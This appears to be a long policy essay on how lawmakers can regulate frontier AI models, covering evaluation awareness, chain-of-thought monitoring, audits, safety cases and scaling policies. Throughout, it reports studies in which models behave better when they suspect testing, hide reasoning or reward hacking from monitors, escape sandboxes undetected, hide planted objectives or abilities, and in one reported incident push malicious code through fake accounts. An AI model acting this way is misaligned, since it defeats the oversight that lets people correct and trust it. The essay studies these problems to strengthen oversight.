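Newer models consider, unprompted, whether they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, which cited the institute's December figures. A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic measured something closer to the effect on behaviour. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed records of automated audits, and a judge model then scored how far the sense of being tested had shaped what Mythos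 5.2 did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the model's system card, which reports that awareness was connected to a concrete choice in 43 percent of the records. The figures for three earlier Claude models were 36, 35 and 32 percent.

The 43 percent figure does not show whether the model behaved better or worse in those cases, or by how much. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of either.

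### Does recognition change behaviour?

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave the same way in tests as in real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in the tests.

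A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, the generally released version of the model, suggests otherwise. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that invited cheating, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced the share of runs with cheating from 34 to 7 percent. It made almost no difference with the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 against 53 percent). peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used only one environment.

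These results may fit together better than they seem. Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling a model it was being evaluated changed its performance very little, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed it a great deal. Giving a false purpose moved results in the opposite direction from giving the correct one. The line that peralice added mentioned behaviour, so it revealed some of the purpose. If the results do fit together this way, a model that knows it is being tested but guesses the purpose wrongly may look more dangerous than it is, and one that guesses correctly may look safer.

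Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests but suspects it is being tested in 96 percent of them. In the worst case for a regulator, suspicion always makes it behave, so only the other 400 tests show what it does when it suspects nothing. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 400, or 7.5 million failures in a billion uses. Nobody has shown that suspicion affects Mythos 5.2 this strongly, but a developer that wants all 10,000 tests to count needs some evidence that it does not.

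Li and colleagues want developers to publish awareness scores next to safety results and to allow, in any safety case, for the possibility that the model behaves differently in use than in tests. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use goes further because it measures this difference directly. But only companies hold records of that use, and the comparison covers only situations that have already come up.

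Some of the best tools for this problem also need access to the model's internals. The 43 percent figure for Mythos 5.2 came from reading activations. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test and then adjusted its activations until it behaved under test as it did with real users. So a rule that relied on behaviour alone might still have to give testers white-box access, so that they could check how well the model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in real use.

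Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested after the summer incident, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have detected that they were being evaluated. More tests of the same sort would not settle the disagreement, because the newer models would be expected to pass under either explanation.

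### The chain of thought as a second proxy

A tester who doubts a model's conduct can read the reasoning text it wrote before acting. That text sometimes contains an open admission, but it can also leave out something that influenced the model.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. Further training on hard problems raised the rate for a Claude model at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions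 and 20 percent on another.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 percent of prompts, but in most tasks they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time. In those tasks, an inspector who searched the models' text for such mentions would have missed nearly every case.

Using a hint takes hardly any reasoning, though, so a model has little need to write about it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from rival AI companies, universities and AISI based their defence of reading the text on this point in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They argued that a model has to use its written reasoning as working memory when a task is hard enough, so a plan too complicated to carry out in one pass through the network should leave traces in the text, even if the model is inclined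 to hide it.

Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity fragile. Training that rewards only results may let a model's written reasoning drift away from readable language, and future models may reason in numbers without writing any text. Developers may also make the text less reliable by training it directly, because a model that loses reward for writing down a bad intention can learn to keep the intention without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how far monitors can rely on the text, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

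A badly drafted law could bring about the last of those dangers. Suppose a statute required every chain of thought in a test to be free of deceptive reasoning. The easiest way for a developer to comply would be to train the model until the text showed no such reasoning, and the regulator could then no longer rely on the text as evidence. It would be safer to require developers to keep the text, show it to evaluators and disclose any training that rewarded or penalised its contents.

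### Is the reasoning still readable?

Recent measurements suggest that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

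The argument about working memory depends on how much a model can do without writing out its steps. AISI's researchers measured this with mathematics problems. ifeng reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had reached about 6 minutes. The more a model can do without writing, the fewer dangerous plans it needs to write down. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave topics out in ordinary use, without an instruction.

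The companies' own findings agree with AISI's. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when they learn they are being monitored. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, copied online as *claude fable 5*, describes the model's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

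Monitoring a model's actions alone cannot fully substitute for understanding it. AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs ($0.36 \times 0.45$). This version lacked the safeguards that Anthropic adds for release.

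Monitors still caught almost every case that required the most complicated actions, and AISI considers monitoring useful where misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. METR found no evidence that OpenAI's agents had successfully tampered with their reasoning text. The chain of thought is therefore still worth reading, and an alarming passage should start an investigation. But the absence of alarming passages was only weak evidence in 2025 that nothing was wrong, and it is weaker evidence now. This is one argument for imposing further duties when a model's reasoning stops being readable.

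### Legal questions that tests can and cannot settle

Tests of behaviour can show that a model has a dangerous ability. If a model gives testers working help with a cyberattack, nobody needs a theory of the model to apply a rule against releasing it without safeguards. Failure on a task is good evidence that the model lacks the ability if testers first trained it on the task, but much weaker evidence if they only asked it questions. A rule that depends on a model being unable to do something should therefore require testers to train a copy without safeguards on the task before testing it.

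Tests can also settle claims about rates in ordinary use. Suppose a company announces that its model refuses 99.9 percent of requests for help with weapons. If the claim is true, an examiner who draws 10,000 such requests at random from a realistic collection should see about 10 failures. If she sees 50, the claim is almost certainly false, and California's attorney general would have evidence for a lawsuit.

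Tests cannot settle whether a model with a dangerous ability would refrain from using it when it believed nobody was watching. Passing a test is some evidence that it would, and stronger evidence if the model behaves the same way in real use. But models in auditing games have hidden a planted objective from testers who could only talk to them, and no number of passes rules out bad behaviour set off by a rare trigger. A law that treated a pass as proof of good intentions would be least reliable for the dangerous models it was written to regulate.

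According to a 2026 Anthropic document cited in *A Calibrated Instrument*, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A law that makes release depend on an evaluator's verdict should allow the evaluator to give none, and lawmakers would have to decide beforehand whether the developer may then release the model.

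## Can required procedures stand in for understanding?

When an evaluator cannot reach a verdict on a model, a regulator can still check whether the company listed the ways the model might cause harm, tested for each one, kept the results and let an outsider challenge its conclusions. American food regulators imposed similar duties in the 1990s because inspectors could not detect bacteria by looking at and smelling carcasses. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) named this approach in *Management-Based Regulation* and worked out when it is likely to succeed. It suits frontier models better than most alternatives, but it depends on officials who can tell a serious plan from one that exists only on paper.

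### Orders to plan

Management-based regulation requires a firm to make its own plan, rather than prescribing the methods it must use or the result it must achieve. Under the American rules for meat and poultry, a company has to analyse its production line, identify the points at which it can control a hazard, and set its own limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It must also write down how it will check the limits and what it will do if a batch fails to meet one. The government can inspect the plan and the records, and can penalise a company that has an inadequate plan or ships contaminated food.

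American regulators wrote similar rules for chemical plants after an accident in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984. A weaker Massachusetts rule requires factories that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but does not require them to carry out the plan.

According to Coglianese and Lazer, the case for such rules is strongest when two conditions hold. The first is that officials can't cheaply measure the result they care about, so they can't set a target for it. The second is that firms differ so much, or change their methods so fast, that no single method would suit them all. Frontier models meet the first condition because nobody can measure the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened. They meet the second because developers' methods change within months, even though only a handful of companies build these models and work in similar ways.

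The theory also assumes that a firm knows more than the government about how its actions lead to harm. A meat packer, for example, knows which machine is hard to clean. An AI developer knows far more than any official about its training data and tests, but it may know little more than the official does about the computation behind a dangerous answer. A duty to plan can bring out what a company already knows. It can also force a company to look for hazards it would not otherwise have paid to study, which Coglianese and Lazer count as one of its main benefits, but no duty can guarantee that the search will find anything.

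### Why a company might prefer not to look

Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's choice in two stages. Planning costs $C_p$. Carrying out the plan is worth $M$ to the firm, and $M$ may be negative. $P_1$ is the penalty the firm expects for not planning, and $P_2$ the penalty it expects for planning and then doing nothing. Both take into account the chance that nobody will notice. Before it plans, the firm can only estimate the average payoff, $E(M)$. It will plan if

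$$E(M) - C_p > -P_1,$$

and then carry out the plan if $M > -P_2$.

Trouble starts when the law penalises only inaction. In one of their examples, planning has a 10 percent chance of revealing a change worth $1 million to the firm. It has another 10 percent chance of revealing a change that benefits only the public, which the regulator will force the firm to make at a cost of $2 million. The average payoff in dollars is then

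$$E(M) = 0.1 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.1 \times 2{,}000{,}000 = -100{,}000.$$

The firm would have a reason to plan if it could ignore the second discovery. But once the regulator can hold the firm to its own findings, the firm is better off not looking.

A developer deciding whether to audit its model's internals has the same incentive. It may have to delay the release if it finds signs of a hidden objective, but it has nothing to disclose if it never looks. If the payoffs are those in the example and the audit costs $50,000, the expected penalty for skipping the audit must exceed $150,000. With SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, the chance of detection would have to exceed 15 percent. Delaying a frontier model would probably cost much more than $2 million, so the penalty would have to be larger too.

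A rule that requires companies to act on their findings therefore also has to require them to investigate. SB 53 lets large developers decide whether their frameworks include any work on model internals.

### Paper compliance

Many firms have complied poorly with rules that require them to make plans. Three years after the seafood rules took effect, most fish processors' plans still fell short. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could visit each processor only once a year, and it examined one product line per visit. On about half of the visits that line was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork.

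Meat and poultry plants had government inspectors on site continuously, and the results were hardly better. In-depth reviews of 47 plants in 2000 and 2001 found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the company had not completed its hazard analysis. The on-site inspectors could judge whether a plant followed its plan but not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought reviewing all the plans in their areas would take up to five more years.

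Food seems to have become safer. Salmonella in meat and poultry fell by about 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product, and illnesses from seven bacteria that federal officials track fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer warn that these comparisons do not rule out other causes. Massachusetts reported that firms' use of toxic chemicals fell by 41 percent in the 1990s and their emissions by 87 percent. But emissions also fell faster than the national average in many nearby states that had no such law. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that management-based strategies can help but are unlikely to work well or reliably enough to be the main tool of environmental protection.

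Food regulators could at least test samples to see whether meat was cleaner under the planning rules. They also kept limits on E. coli and Salmonella alongside those rules. A regulator of frontier models could count small incidents, such as attacks on real computers during tests, but would have to guess how their number relates to the risk of a very large one.

### How bank examiners handle models they can't explain

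Bank supervisors have the longest experience of applying required procedures to models. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) summarises it for local banks and names three elements of validation, the process of checking that a model works as intended:

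- Conceptual soundness concerns the model's design. For a formula that scores loan applicants partly by their years at one address, a reviewer would ask why that should predict repayment and what evidence supports it.
- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still suits its use, for example after the bank starts lending to students, who move often.
- Outcomes analysis compares predictions with results. If the model predicted that 3 percent of borrowers would default and 6 percent did, something is wrong.

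The principle behind all three is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people who can get the model changed. The guidance says this depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators should normally have no part in developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passes validation.

Conceptual soundness is the element closest to understanding, and machine learning made it hard to judge. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for examiners, acknowledged that the logic of some AI models may not be transparent. It based the level of explanation needed on how a bank used the model and how risky that use was. Models for significant decisions, such as whether to grant credit, "should be supported by thorough understanding of how the model arrived at its conclusions".

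That comes close to an understanding standard, but the handbook included no test for "thorough understanding". It told examiners to discuss with a bank's managers how the bank determined whether its staff understood the models, and what limitations and compensating controls they had identified. Examiners therefore assessed the bank's inquiry rather than the model. If the inquiry found problems, the bank could restrict the model's use, give its output less weight or rely on other models. Under the guidance, the bank should reject a model whose flaws were too severe to fix.

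The Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the handbook the same day. The replacement, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the three elements and effective challenge but relaxes the first element. It says that examining a model's theory may be important in some cases, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical in others. A bank could therefore support its use of a neural network by showing that the results mostly match a simpler model's and investigating the cases where they differ.

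Benchmarking is useful but can miss errors that both models share. A second model trained on the same hospital records as the pneumonia model would probably have made the same mistake about asthma, and the agreement would have looked reassuring. A doctor who asked why asthma should protect anyone would have found the mistake. The withdrawn handbook warned that a good match with a benchmark could give a bank false comfort.

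The new guidance also has less legal force. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices that result. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so the best-developed precedent for supervising models does not cover the models that are hardest to explain.

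Regulators have begun to fill that gap. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks, and that in September 2026 the group representing those agencies published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI. Later that autumn, the OCC (2026) issued a framework, drafted with AI's help, for examining generative AI and agents. It suggests that banks rank systems by what could go wrong, how much authority the systems have and how closely people supervise them, rather than by technical sophistication. By that reasoning, a simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos.

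This is sensible for a bank, which can decide not to let a model move money. A frontier developer has less control, because millions of customers decide what to connect its model to. Banks can also check their predictions against thousands of loans and fall back on simpler models. Outcomes analysis can therefore make up for some of what a bank doesn't understand about its model, but a developer can't rely on it for a catastrophe that must be prevented the first time.

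### A safety case that uses evidence from internals

For a frontier developer, the nearest equivalent to showing conceptual soundness is writing a safety case. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) described what one might contain. ASL-4 was a level in the company's safety policy for models more dangerous than any it had released at the time. One sketch relied on mechanistic interpretability, another on controls designed to work even if the model tried to defeat them, and the third on the incentives that training had created. The sketches were hypothetical, and parts of them required research results that nobody yet had.

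A case that relies on internals to show that a model will not sabotage its developer's work has to connect several claims:

1. The model could not carry out serious sabotage without representing something like concealment in its activations.
2. The company's tools detect such representations. Its evidence might be that they did so in copies of the model that researchers had trained to deceive.
3. On a wide range of realistic work, the tools found nothing, or the company has explained every alarm.
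4. The company will keep monitoring after release and will act if an alarm goes off.

A critic can attack any of these claims. A model might do damage through a bad habit that involves no concealment. Tools that catch planted deception may miss deception that developed during ordinary training. The work in the third step may not include the situation that would trigger sabotage, and the company may lack the staff to investigate alarms quickly.

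Small doubts also add up. If a reviewer is 90 percent confident in each of the four claims, and the claims could fail independently, she should be only about 66 percent confident that all four hold ($0.9^4$). The model may still be safe if one claim fails, but this argument would no longer show that it is. Companies can reduce the problem by adding arguments that don't depend on the same tools, as Anthropic did in its August 2026 risk report.

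A legal duty to write such a case would help mainly by making the company state each claim separately, so that someone else can test it. To challenge the second claim, for example, an outsider could plant a fault of her own and see whether the company's tools find it. Without outside tests, the case could easily become a formality, because the company writes it to justify a release it wants to make and may stop looking for problems once the argument sounds convincing.

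### What auditors can do with different kinds of access

How thoroughly an outside auditor can investigate depends on what the company lets her see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) describes black-box access, white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how a company built, tested and deployed a model. An auditor who suspects that a model is hiding an ability to write malware could use each kind of access differently.

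| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's inputs and outputs | Try many requests, including attempts to get round refusals. If all fail, she may not know whether the model can't write malware or won't. |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients as well | Train a copy on malware tasks to bring out the ability, search for effective attacks with the help of gradients, and look for features linked to malware. |
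| Outside-the-box | Training data and methods, code, in-house test results and details of deployment | Find out whether the training data taught the skill, read results that the company did not publish, and aim her own tests at likely weaknesses. |

Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, because nobody can interpret a clean result without knowing that. They also discuss ways to limit the risk of theft, including interfaces that let auditors use white-box methods without copying the weights.

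Outside-the-box access is the most useful kind for checking whether a company followed a procedure, but documents alone may not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. He thinks auditors most need access to people.

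*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if someone is trying to deceive the auditors. A statute could use these levels to specify how thorough an audit must be, and they would stop a company from using the same word for a week of black-box tests and a year of full access. But the levels measure how far outsiders can rely on a company's claims about its safety and security. If a company truthfully reported that it could not explain a dangerous behaviour, even the most rigorous audit would confirm that the report was accurate without explaining the behaviour.

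### Who decides what the state of the art is?

A law that requires a procedure also has to specify how good the procedure must be. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them in a way that reflects the state of the art, and the code of practice expects evaluations to be "at least" that good. This wording lets the duty change with the science. If the drafters had named particular tools in 2025, companies might now have to use methods that researchers have abandoned. When Anthropic published its way of turning activations into sentences in 2026, the other signatories had a new method to consider without anyone having to amend the code.

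In practice, the company is the first to judge what counts as state of the art. The AI Office can disagree and the Commission can impose a fine, which the company can challenge in court. SR 11-7 contained a similar clause, under which the judgements behind a model should be "consistent with published research and with sound industry practice". A bank examiner could consult a large literature and compare many banks. Officials who supervise frontier models have only a few companies to compare. Those companies employ many of the leading researchers and keep some methods secret, so they largely set the standard that officials apply to them.

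Meeting the standard may also achieve little. Judging by the AuditBench results, a company could use the best available methods and still miss many hidden faults. The best tools in that benchmark did not use model internals, so the clause leaves unclear whether a company must study internals at all.

The FDA's seafood rules suggest one way to give companies less control over the decision. The binding rule is general, and the agency publishes a longer guide to methods it would probably accept. A processor may use another method but must show scientifically that it works as well. The AI Office could publish a similar guide and revise it every few months, so that a company using a weaker method would have to defend its choice. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms may treat such a guide as binding, which would discourage them from trying better methods.

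Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier*, proposes a different remedy. She doubts that regulators can set fixed safety standards while the technology changes so fast. She wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points in a model's life where a developer must make a value judgement. Developers would have to say what they decided at each point and on what principle, but they could decide as they liked.

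One of her examples is from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model refuses some dangerous tasks, and testers can't tell from a refusal whether it could have done the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which errs on the side of overstating the danger. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. Its score is 70 percent if refusals count as successes, 40 percent if they count as failures, and 57 percent if the testers leave them out. A report could give any of these as the model's success rate. OpenAI partly disclosed its choice, but Martino Lena objects that the company didn't present it as a choice about which error to prefer, and that no rule required it to.

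Her proposal would let officials compare companies on the same points and question any company that does things differently. It would also suit research on model internals, where a circuit's score can change completely depending on how researchers remove the rest of the model. Companies may answer in stock phrases, as often happens with disclosure rules, and officials would have no grounds for rejecting a bad choice that a company had explained well. Even so, the AI Office could begin soon, since it would not have to wait for researchers to agree on the right answers.

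### Independent auditors and capable officials

Everything above relies on people who are competent and free to challenge a company. Coglianese and Lazer expect private auditors to be somewhat more lenient than government inspectors, because they audit their own clients. A regulator then has to check both the firm and its auditor.

Auditors who work inside the company face further pressure. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also thinks that a company which reserves the right to redact findings has already given up too much. Amodei answers that Anthropic may remove sensitive, privileged or proprietary material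 but may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Edwards still expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions. An agency could solve part of the problem by choosing and paying the auditors, moving them between companies and reading the unredacted text itself. Auditors could still become friends with the staff, but the company could no longer dismiss an auditor it dislikes.

The model may also behave differently with auditors. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models gave more cautious answers, with longer and more critical reasoning, when they took the user to be an AI company's employee. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator using an employee's account may see slightly better behaviour than the public does. The reasoning of newer models also no longer shows that they have recognised the user.

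Staffing is the harder problem. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because it cannot audit a role it does not understand. The AI Office has far fewer specialists than the companies it supervises, but it has fewer companies to oversee than most agencies that enforce planning rules. The American rule on chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 sites, whereas only a few companies build frontier models, so even a small staff could read every safety case in full. It could also read them before release, as Canada's fish inspectors do with processors' plans. But the staff would have to be able to judge the argument in a safety case. Otherwise, like the meat inspectors, they could tell only whether a company was following its plan.

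California chose to pass SB 53 and learn from applying it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, defends the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while officials check the companies' claims. The report says that to implement the law, the state still has to settle which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports. It also calls for a stronger system of evaluation and assessment.

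That last recommendation matters most for understanding, because the law now does much more to secure trust than to secure verification. SB 53 requires no audit, so officials depend mainly on companies' own documents, incident reports and whistleblowers. If California tried to hire more experts, it would be competing with the companies for them. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined the state office that receives companies' risk summaries, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

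## Can the duty to understand grow with a model's capabilities?

Lawmakers who can't hire enough experts to examine every model closely could save their strictest requirements for the models that could do the most damage. Under such a rule, if a model gains capability X, its developer must show Y before continuing. X might be the ability to guide someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a chemical weapon, and Y might be strong evidence that customers cannot trick the model into giving that help. In Hubinger's proposal, Y is understanding, and developers would show more of it as their models became more capable.

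The if-then form spares companies whose models are too weak to cause a catastrophe. It also gives the others time to prepare, because they know what Y is before their models reach X. People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can still agree on what should happen when one does. But the rule fails if nobody can tell whether a model has reached X, or if no developer knows how to do Y.

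### Counting operations

The EU's AI Act measures X by arithmetic. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. A common estimate of the total is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens needs about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just under the threshold. With twice as many weights it needs $1.8 \times 10^{25}$, and the special duties apply.

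A developer can calculate this total before training starts, an inspector can check it against records of chips and hours, and a model cannot lower it by hiding what it can do. But the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Suppose training methods become three times as efficient each year, a rate Anthropic uses in an illustration. After two years, a developer could match an old model at the threshold with a ninth of the computing, about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and avoid the presumption. Letting a finished model reason for longer also makes it more capable without adding to the training total.

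The threshold can also cover too many models. The chairs who led drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter had assumed that the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 providers. In July 2025 they warned that, by some estimates, hundreds of models would pass $10^{25}$ operations within a few years, most of them no longer among the most advanced. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, let providers contest the presumption quickly, and explore thresholds based on capabilities. A small office also couldn't read every safety case in full if there were hundreds of models.

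### Testing for ability

The code of practice also lets signatories use computing power to decide when to test. They choose "trigger points" at which they run quick, often automated, tests of a model, and can set these by time, training compute, stage of development, or the users and tools to which the model gains access. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, puts a trigger point at every doubling of effective compute, roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to reach the same ability without better methods. A developer going from $10^{24}$ to $10^{26}$, a 100-fold increase, would test six times on the way, since $2^6 = 64$ and $2^7 = 128$.

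The company bases its decision on levels called "risk tiers". The European Commission's chapter requires tiers to be measurable and based on capabilities, although a company may add propensities or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached, and the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The company also describes in advance the safeguards each tier calls for, and allows a safety margin for errors such as tests that understate a model's ability. If the risks are unacceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess it again.

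METR's template includes a sample tier for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if it can solve, half the time, security challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would need security that stops most attackers from stealing the weights. Before release, the company would have to verify the identity of customers who want the advanced cyber abilities. An inspector could check most of this. But each signatory writes its own tiers and safeguards, and METR warns that its sample safeguards may not be enough.

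A capability trigger is a test of behaviour, so a model that hides an ability can avoid setting it off. The developer then has no further duty, so it saves money whenever a test understates what its model can do. Lawmakers could reverse the burden of proof by treating a model as having reached the threshold unless the developer trains a copy on the task and shows otherwise. Anthropic made a similar change to its own policy in October 2024, when it began to require positive evidence that a model was far enough from each threshold.

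### Anthropic's promise to pause

That policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has been a test of the if-then form since September 2023. Policies like it became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, so its troubles matter beyond one company. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-3 would begin when a model substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. If the company could not meet a level's safety rules in time, it would pause. If a model had already passed the next level during training, staff would lock down its weights and decide whether to delete them.

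Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, using tests meant to trigger at a sixth of the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of the trigger at one test and have four times as much effective compute at the next, which would still be only $4/6$, or about 67 percent, of the dangerous level. But nobody knew where the dangerous level was. Anthropic later disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer, and it dropped the figure in October 2024.

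Anthropic's plans for ASL-4 came close to requiring understanding once a model reached a given level of capability. The company wrote in 2023 that ASL-4 might require solving open research problems, such as using interpretability to "demonstrate mechanistically that a model is unlikely to engage in certain catastrophic behaviors". It promised to define ASL-4 before it had an ASL-3 model. In March 2025 it dropped its general promise to define each level in advance, arguing that capabilities do not come in neat levels. When it activated its ASL-3 safeguards two months later, ASL-4 was still largely undefined, although the company had published hypothetical sketches of a safety case for it.

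Measuring X was also becoming harder. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research. If it had, the company would have had to make an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. Anthropic admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like, so it published a report on sabotage risk anyway. This was a sensible response to doubt because it gave the public some of the evidence without waiting for agreement on X.

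Two weeks later the company rewrote the whole policy and dropped its unconditional commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had also given ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the end.
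- Governments had acted slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the demands of the higher levels alone. A RAND report called security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

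Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on his blog thezvi, that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. He added in a second post that people had relied on Anthropic's promises when making important decisions.

The critics have a strong case. Anthropic warned in its 2023 policy that higher levels might need research breakthroughs, and it committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. The promise to pause mattered most if the science was not ready, and Anthropic withdrew it once that began to look likely. Its argument about competitors is a better argument for legislation than for withdrawing the promise, since a law can bind all the companies in a country, though not their foreign rivals.

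The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. At the threshold for automated research, it plans alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability". Interpretability research might have had to prove that a model was safe under the 2023 policy, but it is now one part of an assessment.

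Anthropic also publishes goals and grades itself on them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one in October 2026, ahead of the January 2027 target. The goal was to build an automated system that could match all the outside hackers in its bug bounty programme at finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. Outsiders can follow goals like this more easily than a vague promise, but missing one does not stop Anthropic from releasing a model.

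### A trigger that fired

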